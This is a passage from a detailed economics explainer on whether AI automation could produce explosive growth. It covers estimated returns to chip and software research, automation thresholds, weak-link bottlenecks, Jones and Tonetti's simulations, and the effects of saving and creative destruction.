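Ideas for improving chips became harder to find only slowly relative to the progress made, and research productivity fell quickly because the industry improved chips so fast. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density grew by 35 percent a year, while research productivity fell by only 7 percent a year, so Bloom and colleagues put 1 − φ at 0.2, which makes q equal to 5. Compounded continuously, growth of 35 percent a year doubles density about every two years and multiplies it more than three million times over the 43 years they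 studied.

Chips have an unusually low 1 − φ. In the working-paper version of the study, the value is between 3.7 and 7.2 for corn, soybean and wheat yields, depending on how research is counted, and about 1 for the sales of listed companies. The only estimate lower than the one for chips comes from one of the two measures for cotton.

The figure for the whole economy has a different weakness. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the same American data with a model that allows for random fluctuations. They got a q of about 0.25, not far from the published value, but could not show that research had any effect on productivity. Research and productivity had both grown so steadily since 1948 that their correlation was 0.974. For estimating λ and φ separately, the 67 years of data contained about as much information as three independent observations.

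Collecting the same data for longer won't fix this if both series keep growing steadily. It is also unclear which research to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because they did not know how to add up all the relevant research, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

### Software

Erdil and colleagues found better data in computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other, and publish the results. Erdil and colleagues measured output by how much less computing power each new version needed to play equally well, and research input by the number of tests completed per day. Because progress was uneven, they could estimate the two exponents separately. They estimated a λ of 0.39 and a 1 − φ of 0.48, which gives a q of 0.83, with a standard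 error of 0.15.

Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55 percent a year by its testing growth of 23 percent a year would have given a very different answer, 2.4. This shortcut works only when efficiency and testing have both been growing steadily for a long time.

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had just one average rate of progress per field. They measured research input by the number of people publishing papers and combined the data with deliberately vague prior assumptions.

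| Field | Central estimate of q | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming (planning problems) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

A value of about 1 is a reasonable summary for AI software, but the estimate for chess, the field with the best data, is slightly lower. Chess's research input is also unusual because tests use computing power, so the estimate reflects the return to experiments more than the return to extra researchers.

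Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated q for language models directly. When they measured research input by the number of published papers, their central estimate was above 1. They also made an estimate from OpenAI data for 2022 to 2025, when the company's computing budget grew by about 130 percent a year and its staff by 85 percent, both continuously compounded. They weighted computing power by two thirds, its approximate share of research spending, and calculated that research input grew by about 115 percent a year. Software efficiency grew by about 110 percent a year, so q was just below 1.

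Both measures leave out ideas from outside OpenAI. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision. If academic research grew more slowly than research at OpenAI, the true research input grew more slowly than measured, and q is higher than the estimate.

The larger problem is that once AI takes over research, better software can add AI researchers but not chips. In the past, AI companies hired researchers and bought chips for their experiments at the same time. If researchers provide only a third of the research input, a software-only loop has a third of the measured strength. This correction brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

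More recent evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post giving its author's own views, puts software progress at around 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Earlier estimates of q assumed 3-fold. Because the method compares growth rates, replacing 3-fold with 10-fold roughly doubles q if research input stays the same.

But some of that progress may not have come from research. A modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needs about 6 times less computing power than an older design when both are small, and 26 times less when both are 30 times larger. Extrapolating to the scale of recent models gives a factor of more than 20,000. An old invention can therefore look like continuing software progress because companies keep training larger models, which would make estimates of q too high. The extrapolation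 covers five orders of magnitude, so its exact result is unreliable, but existing models of a software explosion leave out this effect. The post concludes that, on balance, such an explosion is less likely than it seemed before, though still possible.

### The thresholds

With q at 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general technology, and with labour receiving 60 percent of income, the condition becomes

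f_software + 5 × f_chips + f_goods + 0.54 × f_general > 1

If the automated share f is the same in every sector, the condition is 7.54 × f > 1, so f has to exceed 13 percent. The other thresholds are derived the same way.

| Where AI does part of the work | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
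| Software research only | 100% is exactly borderline |
| Goods production only | 100% is exactly borderline |
| General research only | Impossible |

Automating chip research has the largest effect in these results. Automating 1 percent of it contributes as much as automating 5 percent of software research or goods production, or about 9 percent of general research. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the ratio between chip research and final goods production at about ten, which is closer to the ratio the condition gives between chip research and general research.

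In the model, automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating another 5 percent makes growth explode. Each additional percentage point raises growth by more than the last because it strengthens a feedback loop that already amplifies growth.

An economy could therefore be much of the way to the threshold when its growth rate has only doubled. The 13 percent figure also holds only if the tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, so that cheap AI labour can always make up for scarce human labour. When the model is extended to complementary tasks, growth explodes only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

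### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years.

An explosion occurs because the sum in the condition is 1.33, well above the threshold of 1. Software research contributes 1, just enough to reach the threshold, and the other sectors add 0.05 × 6.54, or 0.33.

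The speed comes from software efficiency, which triples every year because the computing power needed to train a model of given quality has been falling by about two thirds a year. If λ is 1 and φ is 0, which makes q equal to 1, fully automated software research advances at a rate proportional to the computing power available. Software efficiency would then keep tripling every year with a fixed stock of chips, and would grow ninefold a year if computing power doubled.

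The other 5 percent makes computing power respond to software. The response is weak at first, because AI labour has to increase a millionfold to double the input to chip research. But if software triples every year and then grows even faster, AI labour increases that much within a few years. A rough calculation gives a similar result to the simulation. If software initially triples each year, chips improve by 35 percent a year and investment keeps pace with output, the model reaches infinity after about five years. Delays in investment push the date back.

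This simulation shows what happens if all its assumptions hold for six years. It starts with AI already doing all software research, so the six years do not include the time it takes to reach that point. It also leaves out bottlenecks, and its software loop is at full strength only if AI researchers do not need more chips for their experiments.

If the network model uses Ho and Whitfill's figure, computing power for experiments provides two thirds of the input to software research and researchers provide one third. Fully automating software research then no longer brings the economy to the threshold by itself. AI would also have to do slightly more than 6 percent of the work in the other sectors, so the 5 percent in the simulation would not be enough for an explosion.

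The same change makes an explosion easier if AI automates all sectors equally, lowering the threshold from 13 to about 9 percent. This is because more and better chips would speed up even the software research that people still did. Experiments therefore weaken the case for an explosion in software alone but strengthen the case for one that includes chips and the wider economy.

These two figures assume that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If computing power and researchers were strong complements, a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop software progress from accelerating, whatever the value of q. Ho and Whitfill report that the two look like substitutes if small experiments are informative enough, but like very strong complements if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models.

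### What 13 percent of tasks means

In a Cobb-Douglas economy, a task's weight is its share of spending, regardless of how many tasks there are. If programmers spend a fifth of their paid time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, running experiments and interpreting the results, an AI system that writes all the code has automated 20 percent of their work.

A task's weight also stays the same however cheap the task becomes. If AI does 13 percent of the work that people used to do in goods production, 13 percent of what would otherwise have been wages goes to AI. This is a large amount of automation in the sense that, with labour's share at 60 percent, payments for AI would be about 8 percent of national income, far more than customers pay for it now.

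The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite. Combined with a yearly tripling in software efficiency, this implies that AI labour has been growing about tenfold a year. If AI already did 5 percent of the work in goods production, then in the model this growth would add about 7 percentage points to annual output growth, even before any extra investment. At 1 percent, it would add 1.4 points.

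American labour productivity grew by only about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026, from all causes. One explanation is that AI still does well under 5 percent of production in the model's sense, which would leave the thresholds intact and the economy far from them. The other is that additional AI labour raises output by less than the Cobb-Douglas form implies, which would mean the thresholds are too low. Growth figures alone are not enough to tell which is right, but data on firms' spending on AI could help, because under Cobb-Douglas AI's share of costs would hold steady even as the price of AI labour collapsed.

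It is harder to check how many of researchers' tasks AI has taken over. AI companies already spend more on computing power than on research staff, but this spending doesn't measure automation, because most of it has paid for experiments that people designed.

### If the returns are wrong

The next table repeats the calculation with different returns to research.

| Returns to research | All sectors equally | Software and chip research | Chip research only |
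|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Software: 0.5 instead of 1 | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| Software: 2 instead of 1 | 12% | 14% | 20% |
| Chips: 3 instead of 5 | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| Chips: 1 instead of 5 | 28% | 50% | 100% is borderline |
| Chips: 0.32 instead of 5 | 35% | 76% | Impossible |

The dispute over software hardly affects the first column, but it matters a great deal to whether software alone could cause an explosion. Such an explosion would require automating only half of software research if q is 2, and could not happen if q is 0.5.

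The weak evidence for the whole economy matters even less, because the 13 percent threshold would rise only to 14 percent if research had no effect on general technology.

The result depends almost entirely on chips. A q of 3 is a serious possibility. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from a return of about 5 for all inputs to chip research. If thinking and design make up 60 percent of those inputs, and equipment and materials the rest, automating only the thinking and design gives a return of 3.

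Erdil and colleagues think their criticism of the economy-wide estimate also applies to the other cases Bloom and colleagues studied. They cite an earlier critique by Alexey Guzey and colleagues, who found that the result for chips changed with the choice of research input.

The figure of 5 comes from four decades in which engineers kept shrinking transistors, so even a perfect measurement of it might not hold in the future. If the remaining improvements are harder to find, q will fall as the explosion proceeds. The last row shows what would happen if chips became as hard to improve as the average technology. Growth could still explode, but AI would have to do more than a third of the work in every sector, and automating chip research alone would never be enough to cause an explosion.

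The claim that modest automation could make growth explosive depends mainly on the returns to chip research. If those returns are 3 or more, the claim holds even if other estimates are far off. If they are not unusually high, explosive growth requires AI to do a substantial part of the world's work.

### Why the condition gives no date

The condition depends only on the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, but the date depends on each value separately and on how fast technology is improving at the start.

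The condition treats two kinds of AI software with the same q as identical, even if one takes much longer to reach infinite quality. For example, two kinds could both have a q of 1.2, be fully automated and initially triple in efficiency every year on a fixed stock of chips. If λ is 1.2 and 1 − φ is 1, software quality becomes infinite after about four and a half years. If λ is 0.3 and 1 − φ is 0.25, it takes 18 years.

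For most technologies, the data allow a rough estimate of the ratio but not of the two exponents, because research and technology have grown together. Stockfish is a rare exception, and its λ was well below 1. This suggests that simulations that set λ to 1 may predict the explosion too early, even if they are right that one would happen.

Davidson and colleagues also warn that when the feedback only just passes the threshold, output may take many decades to reach infinity. An economy that automated 14 percent of tasks everywhere would pass it, but people living there might notice only unusually good growth for most of their lives.

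The equations also set no limit on how much research can happen at once, which Ho and Whitfill consider implausible.

### How likely each loop is to accelerate

Given the uncertainty about returns, Forethought estimated the probability that AI progress would keep accelerating after AI had taken over all the work in a given feedback loop. It treated designing better chips separately from producing more chips, which would require robots that can build chip factories.

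| Loop | Estimated q | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 50% | |
| Chip technology | About 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The combined chances are higher because the returns add up, as in Davidson and colleagues' condition. But they are not much higher, because the same obstacle could weaken several loops at once. For example, if greater intelligence turned out to help little with research, all three loops would be weaker.

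The 65 percent for chip technology is the most surprising number, because a return of 4 is so far above the threshold of 1 that it would seem to imply near certainty. Forethought gets to 4 by starting from 3, roughly doubling it because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, and then lowering it because the easiest improvements come first. Forethought is less certain partly because some experts think the current way of making chips is approaching fundamental limits. The same doubt matters most for the 13 percent threshold.

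Chip production has the highest probability despite a lower estimated return, because it works like the AK model. Robots that build robots already give a return of 1, and any improvement in robot technology raises the return above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but Forethought expects innovation to offset this, as it has in the past.

These probabilities are not independent support for the network model. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the 2026 paper, works at Forethought, and the note draws on mathematical work by two of his co-authors, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. Forethought describes the note as rough, and its probabilities are judgements rather than the output of a statistical model. They also leave out regulation and deliberate slowdowns, so in every case Forethought gives a lower chance that progress would actually accelerate.

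## Essential tasks that improve slowly

The 13 percent threshold, like the other thresholds for partial automation, does not hold if tasks are complements. In that case, automating part of the economy produces a one-time increase in output. For growth to explode, machines have to take over the remaining tasks faster and faster, or ideas have to make the remaining human work more productive too.

### When the automated share stays fixed

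In 1986 a rubber seal failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although nearly everything else on board worked. Economists call such essential steps weak links or bottleneck tasks. To describe an economy made up entirely of weak links, Aghion and colleagues use the production function

Y = A × (α × (K/α)^ρ + (1 − α) × (L/(1 − α))^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

Here α is still the share of tasks that machines do, but it is no longer the exponent on capital. Each automated task gets K/α units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − α) units of labour.

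Suppose A and L are 1, ρ is −1 and machines do half of the tasks. Output is 2 with one unit of capital, 3.6 with ten and just under 4 with a thousand. The fixed supply of labour keeps output below 4 however much capital is added. If machines then take over half of the remaining tasks, the limit rises to 16, because half as many tasks need labour and each gets twice as much of it. Once capital has adjusted, growth returns to its old rate.

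Even infinite productivity in most tasks gives only a one-time gain. Suppose every task starts with one unit of input, and productivity becomes infinite in 90 percent of tasks while nothing changes in the other 10 percent. With ρ at −1, output becomes

1 / (0.9/∞ + 0.1/1) = 10

so it rises tenfold. If people did all the tasks before and can now move into the remaining ones, each of those gets ten times as much labour, and output rises 100-fold.

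In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this reasoning to the United States. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. They estimate that all the work people can do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of GDP, and infinite productivity in that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

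The second figure assumes that the freed office workers stay idle. If they could do the remaining human work as well as the people already doing it, the gain would be nearly 50 percent. Neither figure includes gains from inventions that better software or unlimited thinking might make possible.

### Automation that never finishes

Growth can last if automation continues. Suppose machines take over a fraction q of the remaining human tasks every year. They never finish, but people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and the limit that labour sets on output rises at the rate

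q × (1 − ρ)/(−ρ)

When ρ is −1, this growth rate is 2q. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output eventually grows by 2 percent a year, even if the machines never improve.

People also keep most of the income in this economy. If the economy saves 20 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, capital's share of income settles at 35 percent. People earn the other 65 percent, even though they do a share of the tasks that shrinks toward zero. This is an extreme form of Baumol's cost disease. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth expand. For example, people spend a shrinking share of their income on food.

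Faster automation raises growth only up to a point. With the same saving and depreciation rates, machines become scarcer than labour once they take over more than 7.5 percent of the remaining tasks a year. The economy then behaves like an AK model and grows by 15 percent a year, even if automation speeds up further.

Steady automation sustains growth in research too. If machines take over a fraction q of the remaining research tasks each year, and the number of researchers grows at rate n, ideas grow at the rate

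(q × (1 − ρ)/(−ρ) + n) / (1 − φ)

With ρ at −1, φ at −2, and q and n both at 1 percent, ideas grow by 1 percent a year, compared with a third of a percent without further automation.

The formula fails when φ is 1, because a constant research effort then produces constant growth. A one-time increase in automation raises the growth rate permanently, and continuous automation keeps raising it. If q is 1 percent and technology initially grows by 2 percent a year, its growth rate reaches 4 percent after 35 years and 8 percent after 70. This is a Type I explosion, though measured values of φ for the economy as a whole are far below 1.

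The table assumes complementary tasks and a constant number of people.

| Tasks that machines do | Goods production | Research, φ below 1 | Research, φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | One-time gain | One-time gain | Faster steady growth |
| A constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year | Faster steady growth | Faster steady growth | Type I |
| All | Type I if technology keeps improving | Type II if φ > 1 − λ | Type II |

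An economy between the last two rows can also explode. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, technology improved by 2 percent a year and machines took over tasks just fast enough to keep capital's share of income constant. Growth accelerated for as long as this continued. If it continued forever, the result would be a Type I explosion in which people always had essential work and earned a constant share of income. Someone who saw only the constant share would think the tasks were Cobb-Douglas.

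Automation has to keep speeding up to produce this result. With ρ at −1 and nearly all tasks already automated, the yearly percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over must be half the growth rate of capital per worker. Machines must therefore take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year when capital per worker grows by 2 percent, and 10 percent when it grows by 20 percent.

### Scarce labour and stuck productivity

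Output can become infinite even while people are essential. In the earlier economy, where machines did all the research and people made all the goods, the explosion was still Type II because ideas multiplied what each person could produce. Complementary tasks don't change this as long as A multiplies the whole production function, because doubling A then doubles output whatever the value of ρ.

How much ideas raise output depends on whether they improve every essential task. Suppose output depends equally on two tasks, one done by machines and one by people, and ρ is −1. If ideas make both tasks a thousand times as productive, output rises a thousandfold, but if they improve only the machines' task by that much, output does not quite double.

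A task that improves slowly makes an explosion harder to achieve but still possible. If productivity in the slowest task rises only with A^0.1, output eventually rises that slowly too, so each new idea adds less to output and therefore to research. When machines do all the research and people do the slow task, a Type II explosion requires 0.1 × λ to exceed 1 − φ. Few technologies would meet this condition.

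An essential task whose productivity cannot rise rules out a Type II explosion. If people do the task, their number limits output. If machines do it, the economy can add more of them, but they take time to build, so output grows at a constant rate at best, as in an AK model. Natural laws may cap productivity in this way, as Aghion and colleagues suggest for the efficiency of power plants. If the machines' productivity at the task instead rises at a slow, steady pace, growth can still accelerate, and a Type I explosion remains possible.

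### What automation has contributed so far

Jones and Tonetti measured how much of past American growth came from automation. They used official accounts of output, capital and labour for private business and agriculture since 1950, and for four industries from 1987 to 2017. In their model, either a machine or a person can do any task, and a firm switches to the machine once it becomes cheaper. At that moment both cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as the task improves at the speed of machines instead of the speed of people:

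productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline consists of people's improvement at the tasks they do, plus progress unrelated to automation.

To separate these parts, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks, which official statistics don't record. They had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI system, list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated them in each decade. For private business, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

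With an elasticity of 0.3, that rate of automation raises the effective productivity of labour by about 2.4 percent a year. The accounts imply that it rose by 2.3 percent, which implies that people have not got better at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible, since a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950. Machines must therefore account for all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in total factor productivity. Because capital receives only 35 percent of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

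| Sector | Remaining tasks automated per year | Machines' lead in annual improvement | Productivity growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

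The last column shows what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, or after 1987 for the four industries. In private business, capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, and the contribution of better machines would have fallen with it. The figures in the last two columns are lower bounds if firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

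These results also depend heavily on the AI system's estimates. If the true rate of automation were half the estimated rate, the lower bound on machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business and become negative in software. Jones and Tonetti considered using research assistants instead, but decided it would be too much work. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary.

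### Two simulated futures

In Jones and Tonetti's simulated forecasts, ideas drive automation. They improve machines a lot and people a little, and machines take over a task once wages are high enough to make it worthwhile. Research uses a fixed share of output, with λ set to 1 and φ to −2. One version continues the historical trends of private business, and the other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry.

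Each version has three possible outcomes. Machines may eventually do every task, the share of tasks done by humans may shrink toward zero without reaching it, or humans may always do a few tasks. Candidates for those few include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia who is confused at night.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
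| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Above 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Infinite income, but no visible difference for 75 years | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If the human share shrinks toward zero | Growth slowly approaches 19% | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If a few tasks stay human forever | Growth eventually slows to people's pace | Growth eventually slows to people's pace |

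In the private-business version, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant. Growth accelerates because ideas lead to automation and automation leads to more ideas, but the work people still do slows this loop.

In the last row, essential labour prevents the explosion only because ideas improve human work so little. The exponent on ideas in human work is 0.5. With research at the paper's values of λ and φ, it would have to exceed 3 for income to become infinite while some tasks stayed human.

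Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in a number that works like the loop gain γ. If the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, a value above 1 gives a Type II explosion. The number is 2.06 for the computer version and 0.95, just below the threshold, for private business. These results come from the March 2026 version of the paper. In the January draft, the private-business figure was 1.40, and a rough calculation put infinite income 178 years away. The January draft assumed an elasticity of 0.5, and the March version assumes 0.3. Both cite the same survey of estimates, the January draft for a typical median of about 0.5 and the March version for a mean of 0.3.

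In the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* essay *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects weak links to delay the large gains. A blog post about the essay, Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), concludes that the changes will look modest for years, perhaps a couple of decades. That conclusion fits the private-business simulation but not the computer simulation, where growth starts at twice its historical rate.

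Weak links could also make AI dangerous before it masters every task, because damaging one link can break a whole chain. Jones points out that someone could use an AI system that is superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology lab.

### How fast automation has to be

Davidson and colleagues reply that their result, a Type II explosion after modest automation, still holds despite bottlenecks "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". In a simpler model, automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year gives only steady growth, so an explosion requires that fraction to rise as technology improves.

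Suppose that whenever the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, machines take over another c percent of the remaining human tasks. With ρ at −1, output then rises by 1 + 2c percent, 1 percent from the ideas themselves and 2c percent from automation. If research uses a fixed share of output and λ is 1, the explosion is Type II when

1 + 2c > 1 − φ

c must exceed 1 when φ is −2, but any positive c is enough when φ is 0. People still do some essential tasks at every date before the singularity, but their share of tasks falls to zero by the time output becomes infinite.

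The same sum for Jones and Tonetti's private-business economy comes to 2.93, and an explosion requires more than 3. In their calibration, ideas grow by 1 percent a year, which adds 0.5 percent to the productivity of human work, and automating 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks adds another 2.43 percent. If everything else stayed the same, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to just above 0.32 would push the sum past 3. Their historical data are therefore weak evidence about which side of the threshold the economy is on. They are better evidence that the economy would take a long time to explode even if it were past the threshold.

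Complementary tasks are a much bigger problem for the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues, in which AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work elsewhere. If the tasks in every sector were strong complements, excellent software and chips alone could not make output infinite. AI would also have to take over the rest of goods production or the rest of research on general technology within those six years. The original simulation keeps the 5 percent fixed, so this very fast automation would be an additional assumption.

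In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI cannot automate research before it automates everything else. This is a limitation because many forecasts of an explosion start with AI automating research first.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that the standard forecast of slow growth "is implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen". This is only partly true of Jones and Tonetti, since one of their private-business scenarios ends in full automation and an explosion, though not before about 2075. They forecast slow growth until then because they assume that machines will keep taking over tasks at roughly the historical pace. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits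 to Economic Growth* (2026) rejects that assumption. It reports that their fastest scenario, apparently in a later draft, reaches 13 percent growth by 2040, and it predicts at least 30 percent because it expects automation to come sooner.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Better estimates of how easily capital replaces labour would still only set an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them for the same tasks and also give them new tasks, and the estimates combine both responses. The recent estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite range from 0.4 to 0.7. They support the view that tasks are complements, but cannot show whether the elasticity between tasks is above or below 0.32.

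Spending on something that becomes radically cheaper is better evidence of whether tasks are substitutes or complements. Computing power is far cheaper than it was in the late 1990s, but computers' share of American business income has since fallen from around 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent. If tasks were good substitutes, firms would have spent a growing share on computers. The share fell even though computers were taking on new tasks, which is fairly strong evidence that tasks are complements.

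Researchers could apply the same test to AI by tracking the share of costs that firms spend on it for a fixed set of tasks as its price falls. A shrinking share would mean that these tasks complement the others, while a steady share would support the Cobb-Douglas form behind the 13 percent threshold. AI's share of total costs would be a poor guide, since it could rise just because AI was taking over new tasks.

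The pace of automation needs to be measured separately. An annual count of the remaining human tasks, made by fixed rules, would show whether machines were still taking over about 1.7 percent of them each year or had passed the computer industry's 4.2 percent. A high but constant rate would point to fast exponential growth, while a rate that kept rising with technology would support Davidson and colleagues.

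Research may have a different elasticity from goods production, and its elasticity matters more for an explosion. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, proposes linking AI benchmarks to the opportunities for faster progress in each field. It would be useful to study a field where AI has nearly eliminated the cost of a step that used to take a fifth of the research budget. If the elasticity were one half and the other steps were unchanged, the field's output could rise by at most 25 percent. If output rose much more than that without more spending on the other steps, the field's weak links would constrain it less than Jones and Tonetti assume.

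## Saving, incentives and the measurement of output

Once machines can do all the work, an economy's growth rate depends directly on how much people save. Today, a country that saves more becomes richer but does not keep growing faster, provided that saving is high enough for capital to keep up with labour and technology (Trammell and Korinek's "sufficient saving" condition). In the AK model, capital grows at sA − δ, so the saving rate s helps determine the growth rate. The constant saving rate that Aghion and colleagues assume fits the past century, when most people earned wages and could save part of them, but it may not hold under full automation.

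### Saving when wages fall

In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012), Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff described how automation could reduce the saving that finances it. In their model, machines substitute for young, unskilled workers and complement older workers, who have skills and own the machines. Better machines lower young people's wages, so the young save less and invest less in their own skills. The next generation then starts out poorer, and the decline can continue across generations. A government could prevent this by taxing the older people who gain and passing the money to the young.

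Suppose, as a simplified case, that only the young save and that everyone spends all their wealth in old age. The young then have to buy the entire capital stock out of their wages. If a generation earns 100 in total and saves a fifth of it, the capital stock can't exceed 20, however productive the machines are. When machines can do every task, adding more of them no longer raises wages, so capital stops growing and output grows only as fast as technology. This blocks a Type I explosion driven by machines building machines. It also blocks any Type II explosion that needs more and more capital, though not one in software that runs on a fixed stock of chips.

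The case depends on owners of capital never reinvesting what they earn. In reality, wealthy families leave bequests, companies retain profits and governments can invest. If any of them keeps reinvesting a constant share of income from capital, the saving rate falls, but not to zero. In the earlier AK example, A starts at 0.5 and rises by 2 percent a year, while 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Cutting the saving rate from 20 to 5 percent makes the capital stock shrink at first. Capital then reaches any given growth rate 69 years later than it otherwise would, because A has to quadruple to offset the lower saving rate. The Type I explosion still happens unless the saving rate falls toward zero at least as fast as A rises.

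Partial automation is less vulnerable to low saving, because workers keep a constant share of income if tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form. If workers received a fifth of income and saved a fifth of their wages, and no one else saved, total saving would stay at 4 percent of output. The condition for a Type II explosion, γ > 1, does not include the saving rate, so low saving would delay the explosion but not prevent it.

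### Saving when returns rise

Falling wages would coincide with very high returns on capital. In the AK example, a unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year and its owner receives all of it. After wear, that is a return of 45 percent. Economists usually describe how savers respond with the equation

growth of consumption per person = (return on capital − impatience) / e

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future, and e measures how strongly they prefer to keep consumption even over time. If impatience is 2 percent and e is 2, a return of 45 percent leads people to save 53 percent of output, and the economy grows by 21.5 percent a year instead of 5 percent. If e is 4, they save about 32 percent of output and the economy grows by just under 11 percent a year.

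As technology (A) improves, the saving rate in this model approaches the constant 1/e. Constant saving is therefore a more reasonable assumption for a Type I explosion than it looks, though the historical rate of around 20 percent may be too low. The explosion would come sooner if savers responded to returns.

The equation also implies that people who expect to be much richer soon need a high return to save at all. If their income will soon be ten times as large, they have little reason to go without today to add to it. With the same impatience and an e of 2, people would accept consumption growth of 15 percent a year only if capital returned 32 percent a year. This matters for forecasts of very fast growth in the next few years.

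### Innovations that replace one another too fast

Someone also has to pay for research. In an appendix to their chapter, Aghion and colleagues show that AI "could possibly slow or even end growth" by reducing the reward for human research. They use a Schumpeterian model, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who used the term "creative destruction" to describe how new products destroy the businesses built on old ones.

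In such a model, an inventor earns monopoly profits until somebody invents something better. Each innovation raises productivity, and people choose between doing research and producing goods according to which pays more. If profits are constant while they last, then

value of an innovation = yearly profit / (interest rate + replacement rate)

Suppose an innovation earns $10 million a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. If rivals replace innovations every ten years on average, the replacement rate is 0.1 and the innovation is worth $67 million. If they replace it after a year on average, it is worth $9.5 million. If they replace it after a month, it is worth about $830,000, and if they replace it immediately, it is worth nothing. Research that costs $5 million is not worthwhile if innovations last less than about six months on average.

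Growth can stop only if people are still essential to some step of innovation. For example, only people might be able to invent new kinds of product, while AI systems could then improve them without human help. If a rival's AI found a better version on the day a product appeared, the original inventor would earn nothing. Nobody would then pay people to invent new products, and growth would continue only until AI had exhausted the possible improvements to existing ones.

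The result arises because a rival can take over the inventor's market without paying for the work it builds on, which economists call business stealing. This matters less if a patent also covers later improvements, or if one company makes both the original product and the improvements. Public funding avoids the problem, since a university researcher doesn't need a monopoly to earn a salary.

It also fails if AI takes over every step, because no human research is left to discourage. Companies would still have to pay for computing power, but AI might make research cheaper as fast as it made innovations obsolete. If innovations lasted a tenth as long and cost a tenth as much, research would be about as profitable as before.

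In the extreme case, creative destruction stops technology from improving and so blocks both types of explosion, unless people improve technology simply by producing goods. A fully automated economy could still grow at a steady rate by adding machines. But the extreme case requires human research to be essential, privately funded and almost immediately obsolete. A slowdown in some industries during the next few years is more plausible than a permanent barrier.

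### Four percent or fifteen

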